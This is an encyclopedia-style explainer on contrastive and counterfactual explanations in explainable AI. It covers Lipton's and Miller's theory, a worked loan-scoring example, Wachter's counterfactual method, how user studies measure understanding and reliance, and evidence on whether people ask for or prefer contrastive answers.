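# User studies of contrastive and counterfactual explanations of model decisions

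## What are contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and why were they expected to help?

A contrastive explanation of a model's decision explains why the model gave one output rather than another. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually a small one, that would have changed the output. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that develops methods for making the outputs of automated systems understandable to people. Since about 2017, many XAI researchers have expected these explanations to help people more than the usual kind, which lists the factors behind an output. User studies, in which people receive explanations and then carry out a task or rate what they read, have tested that expectation, with mixed results.

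### Fact, foil and a lending decision

A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the output that occurred (the fact) and Q is the alternative output the questioner contrasts it with (the foil). The terms "fact" and "foil" come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought them into wide use in XAI.

Suppose that a lender scores each applicant with the formula

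s = 0.04 × income − 0.06 × debt ratio − 0.2

where income is in thousands of dollars and the debt ratio is a percentage. The lender approves the loan if s is 0 or more, refers the application to a person if s is anywhere from −0.3 up to 0, and denies it below that. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 40 scores 2.0 − 2.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, so the lender turns her down. The denial is the fact. She may have either of two foils in mind, approval or referral.

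The usual explanation for such a case is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number measuring how much it contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are two well-known methods for computing these numbers. In the lender's case, we can compute them by hand by comparing the applicant with an average one, who has an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 35, and scores 0.1. Our applicant's income is 10 lower, which lowers her score by 0.4, and her debt ratio is 5 higher, which lowers it by 0.3. The attributions are these two changes, −0.4 for income and −0.3 for debt, and they add up to the whole gap between 0.1 and her score of −0.6.

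These two numbers stay the same whether she wonders why she was not approved or why nobody looked at her file. In this sense, a feature attribution is non-contrastive. It does involve a comparison, but with an average input rather than an alternative output. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call such explanations "unilateral" because they justify the system's choice in isolation.

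A contrastive explanation depends on the foil. If the foil is approval, the lender could tell her that it approves people on her income when their debt ratio is 30 or less, and that hers is 40. If the foil is referral, the threshold is 35. The counterfactual explanations use the same thresholds but state them as changes to her application.

| Explanation | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Income contributed −0.4 and debt ratio −0.3, relative to the average applicant |
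| Counterfactual, with approval as foil | With an income of 65, or a debt ratio of 30, she would have had the loan |
| Counterfactual, with referral as foil | With an income of 57.5, or a debt ratio of 35, a person would have reviewed her case |

### Lipton's difference condition

Not every cause of the fact answers a contrastive question. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, which Miller quotes, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates this with two men, Smith and Jones, of whom only Smith contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill if Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, it still caused Smith's paresis but no longer explains the contrast.

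The lender's case works the same way. Suppose the applicant has a neighbour who also earns 50 but has a debt ratio of 30. The neighbour scores exactly 0 and gets the loan. The applicant's income helped cause her denial, since she would have been approved with an income of 65. But she and her neighbour earn the same, so only their debt ratios explain why the lender denied her and not the neighbour.

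Lipton developed the rule as an alternative to the philosopher David Lewis's earlier proposal, which was to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lewis's proposal counts too many causes as explanations. Even if both Smith and Jones had syphilis, on his account Smith's syphilis would explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis, because it would not have been a cause of paresis in Jones. Similarly, the applicant's income would explain why the lender denied her and not a neighbour who earns exactly as much.

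Lipton points out that his own rule also has a gap, since it works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. An applicant who asks why the lender denied her rather than approving her has supplied only one. Lipton suggests that many contrastive questions rest on a question about a single case: how would things have had to be different earlier for the outcome to be different? That question is hopelessly vague on its own, because there are so many ways an outcome might have failed to occur. A specific foil makes it less vague by narrowing down what happened instead and holding fixed whatever the two cases have in common.

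A counterfactual explanation provides something very close to this. The altered application, identical to hers except for a debt ratio of 30, serves as the missing neighbour.

### The nearest input with a different output

The standard formulation of counterfactual explanations came from a dispute in data protection law over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that it creates no legally binding right of that kind, but that companies could still offer something useful without revealing how their models work. Under their definition, an explanation gives the values of certain variables that led to the model's score, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had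 stayed constant. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the old ones, which gives the "closest possible world", a phrase they borrowed from philosophy.

They find this input by solving an optimisation problem. For a model f, an original input x and a desired output y′, they look for the new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second, d, measures the distance between the new input and the original. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. In practice, the problem is solved repeatedly with increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike in training, the model's weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The desired output y′ represents the foil. It is 0 when explaining why the lender did not approve the loan, and −0.3 when the foil is referral.

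The explanation depends heavily on the choice of d. If we measure distance in the lender's case as the sum of squared changes, with no adjustment for units, the nearest approved application has an income of about 54.6 and a debt ratio of about 33.1, so both features change. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes instead, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies across people. This tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to put into words. It also means that a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. If the typical spread is 15 for income and 5 for the debt ratio, raising income to 65 has a distance of 1 and cutting the debt ratio to 30 has a distance of 2, so the explanation tells the applicant about income. If debt ratios typically vary by 20,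 the order reverses and the applicant hears about the debt ratio instead, even though the model is the same.

Wachter and colleagues show that a poor distance measure can produce an impossible counterfactual, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for the change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With unadjusted squared distances, and with race restricted to its two permitted values, the counterfactual gave one strong student a previous grade average of −1.6. The measure they recommend instead lowered the student's exam score from 48 to 32.4 and left the grade average unchanged. For the Black students in their examples, the counterfactual also changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that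 leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the dependencies between the decision and the facts.

A single counterfactual can be a poor guide because it may depend on something the person cannot change, even when she could have taken another route. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals, and they concede that the smallest change may not be the most helpful. The lender's applicant might find it far easier to pay down 10 points of debt than to earn another 15,000 dollars, but the distance formula does not reflect that difference unless someone builds it in.

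All of these changes are to the input. Researchers can also make comparable changes inside a network. In activation patching, for example, they replace an internal activation with its value from another input. But Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that required no knowledge of a model's internals.

### Two outputs and several

Writers on XAI often treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as the same thing. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020), for example, uses "contrastive explanation" for the answer to "How could I alter the data to get outcome X?", which is a request for a counterfactual. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) present a counterfactual about a loan as the answer to the contrastive question "why A rather than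 B?". Buçinca and colleagues object that the two differ when a model has several possible outputs, and that the distinction blurs only when it has two.

The distinction blurs when there are only two possible outputs. If the lender drops the referral category and simply approves or denies, approval is the only possible foil for a denied applicant. Any change to her application that alters the output must produce approval, so finding the nearest different output also answers "why denial rather than approval?". The two explanations then differ mostly in phrasing. One compares the applicant with people whom the lender approves, and the other describes a change in her own figures.

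Restoring the referral category changes two things. The first is which foil the explanation addresses. A search for the smallest change that yields *any* other output will stop at referral, because referral requires a gain of 0.3 points and approval requires 0.6. The applicant then learns that a debt ratio of 35 would have changed the outcome. If she was expecting the loan, this is correct but doesn't tell her what approval would have required. Wachter and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a target output in advance, but somebody still has to choose the target.

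The other difference is in content. A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes, but it need not specify an input that would have produced the second one. Miller's running example is a system that sorts pictures of arthropods. A contrastive explanation of why it labeled a picture a spider rather than a beetle could be that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. This is not yet a counterfactual explanation, because a six-legged animal with a spider's eight simple eyes and no wings matches nothing in Miller's table of types. The eyes and wings would also have to change to make the animal a beetle.

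Miller also points out that "counterfactual" is used in two senses, which can be confusing. Philosophers analyse causes by imagining that the *cause* had not occurred, and call that imagined case the counterfactual. Some authors use the same word for the foil, which is an alternative to the *effect*. In the lender's case, a debt ratio of 30 is a counterfactual and approval is a foil.

### Why researchers expected a benefit

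The expectation comes mainly from a paper by Miller that circulated from 2017 and was published in 2019. Miller complained that XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who best understand a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had studied how people explain things to one another for decades. Miller surveyed more than 250 of their publications and drew out four findings that he thought most XAI researchers did not know. People select one or two causes rather than reciting all of them, they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and they treat explanation as a social exchange. The finding he emphasized most is that explanations are contrastive: people ask why P happened rather than Q, not simply why P happened.

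He gave two reasons why this should matter to the designers of AI systems. One is that the foil gives information about the person asking. People tend to ask about what surprises them, so the foil is often what they expected, and naming it points to the part of the model they do not understand. An applicant who asks why the lender did not refer her case presumably knows that she fell short of approval but thought she came close, so the useful reply is about the −0.3 threshold.

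The second reason is that contrastive explanations need less information. Following Lipton, Miller holds that it is usually easier to answer a contrastive question than to give a full explanation, because one needs only the difference between two cases and can ignore what they share. A full explanation of why the system labelled a picture a spider must cover legs, eyes, stinger and wings, while an explanation of why it chose spider rather than beetle needs only the number of legs. The foil also determines which feature to mention. The number of legs doesn't distinguish a fly from a beetle, since both have six, so the explanation is instead that the fly has five eyes and the beetle has two.

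Lipton adds a practical argument. Suppose you had a complete explanation of why your car is belching black smoke, a list of laws and conditions from which the smoke follows with certainty. The car needs many of those conditions to run at all, so removing one may just stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* is much more likely to lead you to the part that needs repair.

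The economy argument may have little force for an AI model. The causes of a real event stretch back indefinitely, but the lender's formula has only two features and a constant, so a full explanation fits on one line. Miller considers a similar objection and answers that size is not the only issue. People "seem to be cognitively wired to process contrastive explanations", so "one can argue" that laypeople will find them more intuitive and more valuable. His hedging is appropriate, because he infers this from how people explain things to each other, and the paper reports no test of it with explanations of an AI system.

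He also acknowledges the main practical difficulty, which is that people often leave the foil unsaid. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may mean why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open it for her. "She was hot" answers the first question, but it wouldn't help someone wondering why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot explains either action. Reading every question as "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help either, because, as Lipton shows, answering that amounts to listing all the causes again. The system has to ask for the foil or guess it. Buçinca and colleagues complain that many methods do neither and use the closest alternative in the model, which may be unrelated to what a person would have expected. They propose predicting the answer a person would probably have given and using that as the foil.

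Counterfactuals in particular were expected to help because of what people could do with them. Wachter and colleagues wanted an explanation to help a person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a better result next time, which the literature calls recourse. They argued that none of these aims depends on knowing a model's internal logic, and that it is doubtful anyone could convey that logic to a layperson. Even their small network, trained on law-school data, had 941 weights, and large networks have more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds around seven items. A counterfactual contains roughly the minimum information needed to alter a decision. They supported the proposal with worked examples from the law-school data set and another on diabetes risk, but did not test it on people.

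Later work joined the two lines of argument. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes the counterfactual explanation of Wachter and colleagues as embodying Miller's principles of everyday explanation, most notably because it is contrastive. Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, writes that counterfactual explanations effectively capture the contrastive way in which people think, and prefers them to feature importances because they also give a rejected loan applicant something to act on. Counterfactuals thus inherited the support that Miller had collected for contrastive explanation. This is reasonable enough for a lender with two possible decisions, but less so for a model with many outputs, where the counterfactual may address a foil other than the one the user has in mind.

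Tešić and Hahn warn about using counterfactuals for recourse. Most AI systems capture correlations, so a counterfactual that is true of the system may not be true of the world. The lender would have approved the applicant if her debt ratio had been 30, but it doesn't follow that cutting her debt would make her any more likely to repay the loan.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument from the social sciences consists of three claims that are usually presented together, but each could be true while the next is false.

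**(a) Why-questions carry a foil.** In *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that presents some key ideas from Miller's survey, Miller and colleagues write that explanations are contrastive, then correct this to "more accurately, why-questions are contrastive." Psychological experiments give the claim some support, and most philosophers accept at least a moderate version of it. *Explanation and determination* (2011) reports common agreement that "most or all" explanations involve contrasts, often implicit ones. Philosophers still dispute whether it is most or all. Gijsbers's *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (2017) presents contrastivism, the view that all explanation is contrastive, as one of two apparently incompatible positions. Lipton writes only that "many" why-questions are contrastive, and Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, recognises plain why-questions as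 well as contrastive ones. Miller also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They argue that people typically ask plain questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something unexpected has happened. If they are right, the case for a contrastive answer is strongest when the model has surprised someone.

**(b) People prefer contrastive answers.** This does not follow from (a). The applicant may be asking why the lender rejected her rather than approved her, and still prefer the full list of factors, perhaps because it looks more thorough or because she suspects a short answer is hiding something. Miller's remark about how people are wired is an argument for (b), and it needs its own evidence.

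**(c) Contrastive answers improve understanding and decisions.** This claim matters most in practice and is the furthest from the philosophy. Lipton's point about economy mainly concerns how hard it is to give an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues explicitly state the further hypothesis that people should learn more from contrastive explanations because they are shorter and address a gap in knowledge.

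The lender's case shows why (c) could go either way. Suppose the applicant hears only that a debt ratio of 30 would have got her the loan. She knows precisely what would have changed her own result, but she cannot tell whether the lender would approve someone with an income of 90 and a debt ratio of 55 (it would, since that applicant scores 0.1). If she also hears that an income of 65 would have been enough, and knows that the formula is linear, she can work out that 1,500 dollars of income offset one point of debt and so predict every approval the lender will make. The feature attributions, together with the average applicant's figures, would give her the same exchange rate between income and debt but not the approval threshold. Each explanation leaves out something that the other supplies, and the counterfactual is short partly because of what it omits. Analysing the concept of explanation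 cannot settle whether real people draw such inferences from either kind.

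## How do experiments measure whether an explanation helped?

Researchers randomly assign participants to groups that receive different explanations, or none, and compare how the groups do afterwards. They may measure how well participants predict the model's outputs, make decisions with its advice, or manage without it later, or how satisfied they are with the explanation. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another, so a report that explanations "helped" means little unless we know which outcome the researchers measured.

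### A typical experiment

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues ran a fairly typical experiment on loan decisions. They trained a classifier on a public data set to approve or reject applications based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. They recruited 252 people online and randomly assigned each to one of six versions of a counterfactual explanation. Three versions gave a single value that would have secured the loan, such as an income of $1,000, and three gave a range of values. Within each set, one version used numbers, one used sentences and one used a picture.

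The participants played the part of loan applicants. They saw a series of decisions with explanations and answered twelve questions that had right and wrong answers, which gave a score for objective understanding. They also rated how well they understood the system, which gave a score for self-reported understanding. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute a reliable difference between the groups to the explanations. The groups that saw ranges did better on both scores, though a range also contains more information than a single value.

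Many experiments separate a training phase from a test phase. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had students study 16 examples of a model's inputs and outputs without explanations, then predict its outputs on new inputs. The students then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made their predictions again. The change in their accuracy measures what the explanations added to the examples alone. But a second look at the examples might help by itself, so a stricter design would add a group that studies them twice without explanations.

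Researchers also have to decide whether participants can see an explanation of the test case. If they can, the explanation may reveal the answer. Someone who reads that an applicant "would have been approved with a debt ratio of 30" knows that the lender did not approve her. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME has the same problem because its explanations include a predicted output, so they tested people on inputs without explanations. This test is harder because participants must apply what they learned from one case to another.

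The comparison group determines what a positive result means. If people who see counterfactuals do better than people who see no explanation, the counterfactuals helped, but the contrast with a foil may not be the reason, since feature attributions might have helped just as much. To test whether the contrast matters, an experiment needs a group that sees a non-contrastive explanation, ideally one with the same amount of information.

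### Predicting the model

In the most direct tests of understanding, people predict what the model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two such tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In one, forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on an input. For the lender in the previous section, a person might predict the decision on a new applicant with an income of 90 and a debt ratio of 55.

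Counterfactual simulation starts from a case whose output the participant already knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim would ask the participant what must change to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal instead altered the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because this is easier to run at scale. Recent work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the test in the same way. For example, our applicant has an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 40, and she scores −0.2, so the lender refers her case to a human reviewer. The question could be what happens if her income rises to 60. The altered case should not be the one in the explanation. If participants have just read that a debt ratio of 30 would have got her the loan, asking about that ratio only tests their memory.

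People can also score well on simulation tests without understanding the model. Suppose the lender's model correctly predicts who will repay in 90% of cases. A participant who knows a lot about lending could ignore the model, predict who will repay, and still match its output about 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing inputs so that the model was right on only half of them. They also required a prediction on every input, because an explanation that covers only a few cases could look better than it is if people skipped the rest.

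A good score on such a test shows that a person can predict what the model will do on similar inputs, but not that she can tell when the model is wrong. She might correctly predict that the lender will turn down an applicant without suspecting that the applicant would have repaid.

### Deciding with the model's advice

In other experiments, participants make the decision themselves with a recommendation from an AI. Task accuracy is the share of cases they get right. It is the obvious measure of decision quality, but participants who behave very differently can have the same accuracy.

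Suppose two people each decide 14 cases with two possible answers, and the AI recommends the right answer in 10 of them. One person follows every recommendation and gets 10 cases right. The other follows 8 of the 10 correct recommendations and 2 of the 4 wrong ones, and overrides the rest. She also gets 10 cases right, 8 by following the AI and 2 by overriding it.

| | Follows everything | Follows selectively |
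|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 10 of 14 (71%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Over-reliance (wrong advice followed) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Under-reliance (correct advice rejected) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The tie depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right on only 7 of the 14 cases and both people kept the same habits, the person who always follows the AI would get 7 right and the selective one about 9. If it were right on 13, they would get 13 and about 11. An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often will raise accuracy in experiments where the AI is accurate and lower it where the AI is inaccurate.

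Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance help distinguish better judgement from greater agreement with the AI. If an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad, at least one rate should fall and neither should rise. If it only makes the advice more persuasive, under-reliance will fall and over-reliance will rise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance, so some may not show whether a fall in over-reliance came from better judgement or from general distrust of the AI.

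Even together, the two rates don't show whether a person who agrees with the AI followed its advice or reached the same answer alone. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 deal with this by asking for an answer both before and after the advice. Suppose that, of the 10 cases the AI got right, our selective person initially got 7 right and kept those answers, then switched to the AI's answer on 1 of the other 3. She "accepted" 8 correct recommendations, but the advice helped her on only one case.

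When participants answer each case both before and after seeing the AI's advice, researchers can calculate *relative AI reliance*, which is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. They can also calculate *relative self-reliance*, which is how often people keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Measuring only one of these would have missed either the benefit or the harm. However, asking for an initial answer makes everyone think before seeing the advice, which people may not do in ordinary use.

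None of these measures shows whether the person has learned to do the task. To test this, researchers take the AI away and have participants decide new cases alone, preferably after a similar test at the start. Unlike forward simulation, this test scores answers against the truth rather than the model's output, so a participant who has learned the model's mistakes would predict the model well but do the task badly. A test given a few minutes after training cannot show whether the skill will last.

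### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Questionnaires are easier to run than any of these tests. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that most researchers who study trust ask people to report it, commonly on a five-point or seven-point scale. Other scales cover satisfaction, fairness and how understandable an explanation seems. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses a data set in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on eight such scales.

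Ratings are the right way to measure what people like, and it matters whether a rejected applicant finds her explanation satisfying. Ratings are much weaker evidence of what people understand or do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A high trust rating is also not necessarily good, because the AI may not deserve that trust.

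Two studies got different results on whether ratings track objective understanding, but the results are compatible because the studies asked people to rate different things. VanNostrand and colleagues asked people how well they understood the system, and those who gave higher ratings also tended to score higher on the twelve questions that tested their understanding. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate the quality of each explanation and found no sign that these ratings predicted how much it helped.

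### Sample size and null results

Many results in this literature are null, so it matters how large an effect an experiment could have detected. Researchers usually express effect size as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores on a twelve-question test have a standard deviation of 2 questions, an explanation that raises the average by 0.7 questions has a d of 0.35.

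Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result if the effect is real and has a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, with two equal groups and one score per person, the required number of people is

n per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. An effect of 0.35 requires about 128 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 requires about 392. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

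If the loan experiment's groups were equal in size, 126 people saw single values and 126 saw ranges, which is enough to detect a d of about 0.35 with 80% power. Only 84 people saw each style of presentation, so a comparison between two styles had that much power only for a d of about 0.43 or more. The researchers found no significant effect of presentation on understanding, but they could have missed a modest one. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. If that many people were split evenly between four conditions, each group would have about 77, and the smallest d the experiment could reliably detect would be about 0.45. Designs in which each person sees several conditions can detect smaller effects, since they compare people with themselves.

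A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with an effect that matters. The confidence interval shows how large that effect could be. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people correctly overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.515). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.20. If the rate without explanations is 40%, this corresponds to a rate with explanations of roughly 32% to 44%. The explanations may therefore have had no effect, or they may have made people noticeably worse at catching errors. To claim that an explanation has no meaningful effect, researchers have to specify in advance which effect sizes they would consider negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range.

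Small experiments also distort the positive results. With 20 people in each group, a difference is significant only if the observed effect size (d) is at least about 0.64. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it at least threefold.

### How often researchers test counterfactual methods on people

Papers on counterfactual explanations often cite a figure of 7% to show how rare user studies are. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that 7 of the 100 papers introducing them had compared the method with another one in a user study. User tests of any kind were more common, with 25 papers testing their own method on people in some form, usually against no explanation (the abstract gives 21%). When papers that tested counterfactuals in general, without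 a specific method, are also counted, 36 of 117 included a user study.

These numbers are more than five years old, but *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still rely on them. A newer count for counterfactual methods is hard to find.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) published a newer count, covering XAI as a whole, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 XAI papers in a large database. Of these, 253 mentioned something like a user evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method on people. This share is probably too low, because the search would miss a paper that described its user study in other words or only in the main text. Suh and colleagues say that even if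 they were off by a factor of ten, the share would be just 7%, a number unrelated to Keane's figure. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested a method with users. The share depends heavily on which papers one counts, but all of these counts put it well below half.

Some of the tests were also poor. According to Suh and colleagues, many papers simply asked people whether an explanation was explainable or compared it with an obviously worse one, and 13 of the 128 did not report how many people took part.

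### Computed metrics as a substitute

Most researchers who develop counterfactual methods compute quality metrics instead of testing people. Common metrics include sparsity, the number of features the counterfactual changes, and proximity, its distance from the original input. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such proxies mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated. Researchers have mostly not done this validation for counterfactuals. Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that confirmed which distance measure matches people's sense of closeness.

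In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven common metrics with people's ratings. They generated 85 counterfactuals for three models, which classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people by obesity level, and patients by whether they had heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

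Across all 85 counterfactuals, six of the seven metrics had almost no correlation with this score (below 0.1 in either direction). The exception was the "trust score", which measures whether the counterfactual lies closer to known examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. It does not measure people's trust. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.307, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Combining several metrics did not reliably improve the predictions, and most of the resulting models predicted the ratings less well than guessing the average.

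The overall figures partly hide differences between the tasks. In the mushroom task, several metrics had moderate to strong negative correlations with the ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. In the obesity task, the correlations were mostly positive, and they infer that people wanted more comprehensive explanations. Both interpretations assume that a higher number means a better rating, but the questionnaire ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so they hold only if the researchers reversed the scale first. Either way, a metric that correlates positively with ratings in one task and negatively in the other is not a general measure of quality.

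Each task had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, and the sample size here is the number of counterfactuals rather than the number of raters. The study therefore had 80% power to detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. It gives good reason to doubt that any of these metrics can substitute for people's opinions, but it could easily have missed a weaker relationship within a single task.

The study also measured only perceptions. Participants never had to predict a model's output or use it to make a decision, so we do not know whether the metrics track how useful a counterfactual is. A counterfactual that changes a single feature might get mediocre ratings and still improve people's predictions. To find out, researchers would have to compute the same metrics for the explanations in a simulation test and check which metrics correlate with higher scores.

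## Do people ask for contrastive explanations and prefer them?

People ask contrastive questions about AI systems, especially when an output surprises them, although in some settings these are only a small share of their questions. The evidence that people prefer contrastive answers is weaker. In studies that let people choose, contrastive and counterfactual explanations are often less popular than fuller ones that make no comparison. They do best when the decision is unfavourable.

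### The psychology behind the claim

Miller's case rests partly on experiments about how people pick out causes. In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986), the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski gave people short descriptions of events, with information about how other people behave and how the same person behaves elsewhere, and asked what caused each event. The causes people chose depended on what they considered normal for that kind of event. Hilton and Slugoski concluded that people compare an event with the normal case and cite whatever was abnormal. On this account, someone explaining a house fire mentions the faulty wiring and not the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed both.

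In Ann McGill's *Context Effects in Judgments of Causation* (1989), students explained why they, or their best friends, had chosen their college major. They gave answers about the subject when the question stressed the major, and about the student's own interests and needs when it stressed the person. The implied foil therefore affected which causes people cited for the same choice.

These experiments measured which causes people mention and how they interpret why-questions. They are good evidence that a why-question can have an unstated foil. But none of the participants were trying to understand a machine, and the researchers did not test whether one kind of answer informed listeners better than another.

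### What people ask AI systems

Some researchers have collected the questions people ask about AI systems, and their results differ widely. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) gathered 168 questions about a planning system, which works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They classed 151 of these (89.9%) as contrastive why-questions about specific decisions in the plan.

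Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, found that less than 3% of the questions people wanted household robots to answer were explicitly contrastive. They showed 100 people videos and written reports of the robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and only 28% of those stated a contrast, as in "why did you pick an orange and not any other fruit?" People more often asked what exactly the robot had done or what else it could do. Participants also rated how important it was for the robot to answer each question, and why-questions had the second-lowest average of the 12 categories. Questions about how the robot would handle problems and make sure its actions were correct had the highest ratings.

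Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Krarup and colleagues counted questions as contrastive even when they did not name a specific alternative action, whereas the 28% covers only questions with a stated contrast. Wachowiak and colleagues argue that people would expect a contrastive answer to the other why-questions too, since "why did you choose the orange?" presumably means "why the orange rather than the other fruit on the table?" That may be right, but it relies on theory, and their data can't show it. Even if every why-question in their collection implied an alternative, nine in ten questions were not why-questions.

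Whether people ask contrastive questions probably also depends on the situation. In interviews for *Questioning the AI* (2020), people who build AI products said that users' why-questions naturally arose after something surprising or abnormal, and often implied "why not what I expected?" This fits Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people ask contrastive questions mainly when something unexpected has happened. The robot videos came mostly from public demonstrations, which may have contained few surprises. The interviewees also complained that existing tools could answer "why" but not "why not". One described how LIME attributed a prediction of poor sales to a boot cut but did not show whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

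Requests for counterfactuals seem to be common. Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, built a chatbot that discussed a model's predictions of who would have survived the sinking of the Titanic. Of the 621 conversations they analysed, 73 included a general why-question and 72 included a what-if question, such as what would happen if the user had travelled in first class. In another 24, people asked how to improve their chances. Only one conversation included a question they labelled "contrastive", but they reserved that label for questions about why two passengers had different predictions. They counted "why is my chance so low?" as a plain why-question, though it has a fairly obvious foil.

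Most of these users came from the data science community, and some may have seen a demonstration of the chatbot, so the proportions may not hold for the public. In a what-if question, the user proposes a change and asks for the result, whereas in a counterfactual explanation the algorithm selects the change. The 24 conversations about improving one's chances are closer to what Wachter and colleagues had in mind.

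### Short answers about a robot and a drone

People who ask a contrastive question may not prefer a contrastive answer. Winikoff (2026) tested this in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, using belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. These software agents choose actions by working through a tree of goals, where conditions determine which branches are open. Winikoff's program explains an action in full by listing the goals it served, the conditions that allowed it and the preferences that decided between open branches. Given a foil, the program leaves out whatever does not help explain why the agent chose the action over the foil.

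In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If someone asks why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, only two parts remain, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own. Winikoff repeated the comparison on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Beyond about ten parts, full explanations could keep growing while the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length. This is good support for Miller's point about economy, at least for agents of this type.

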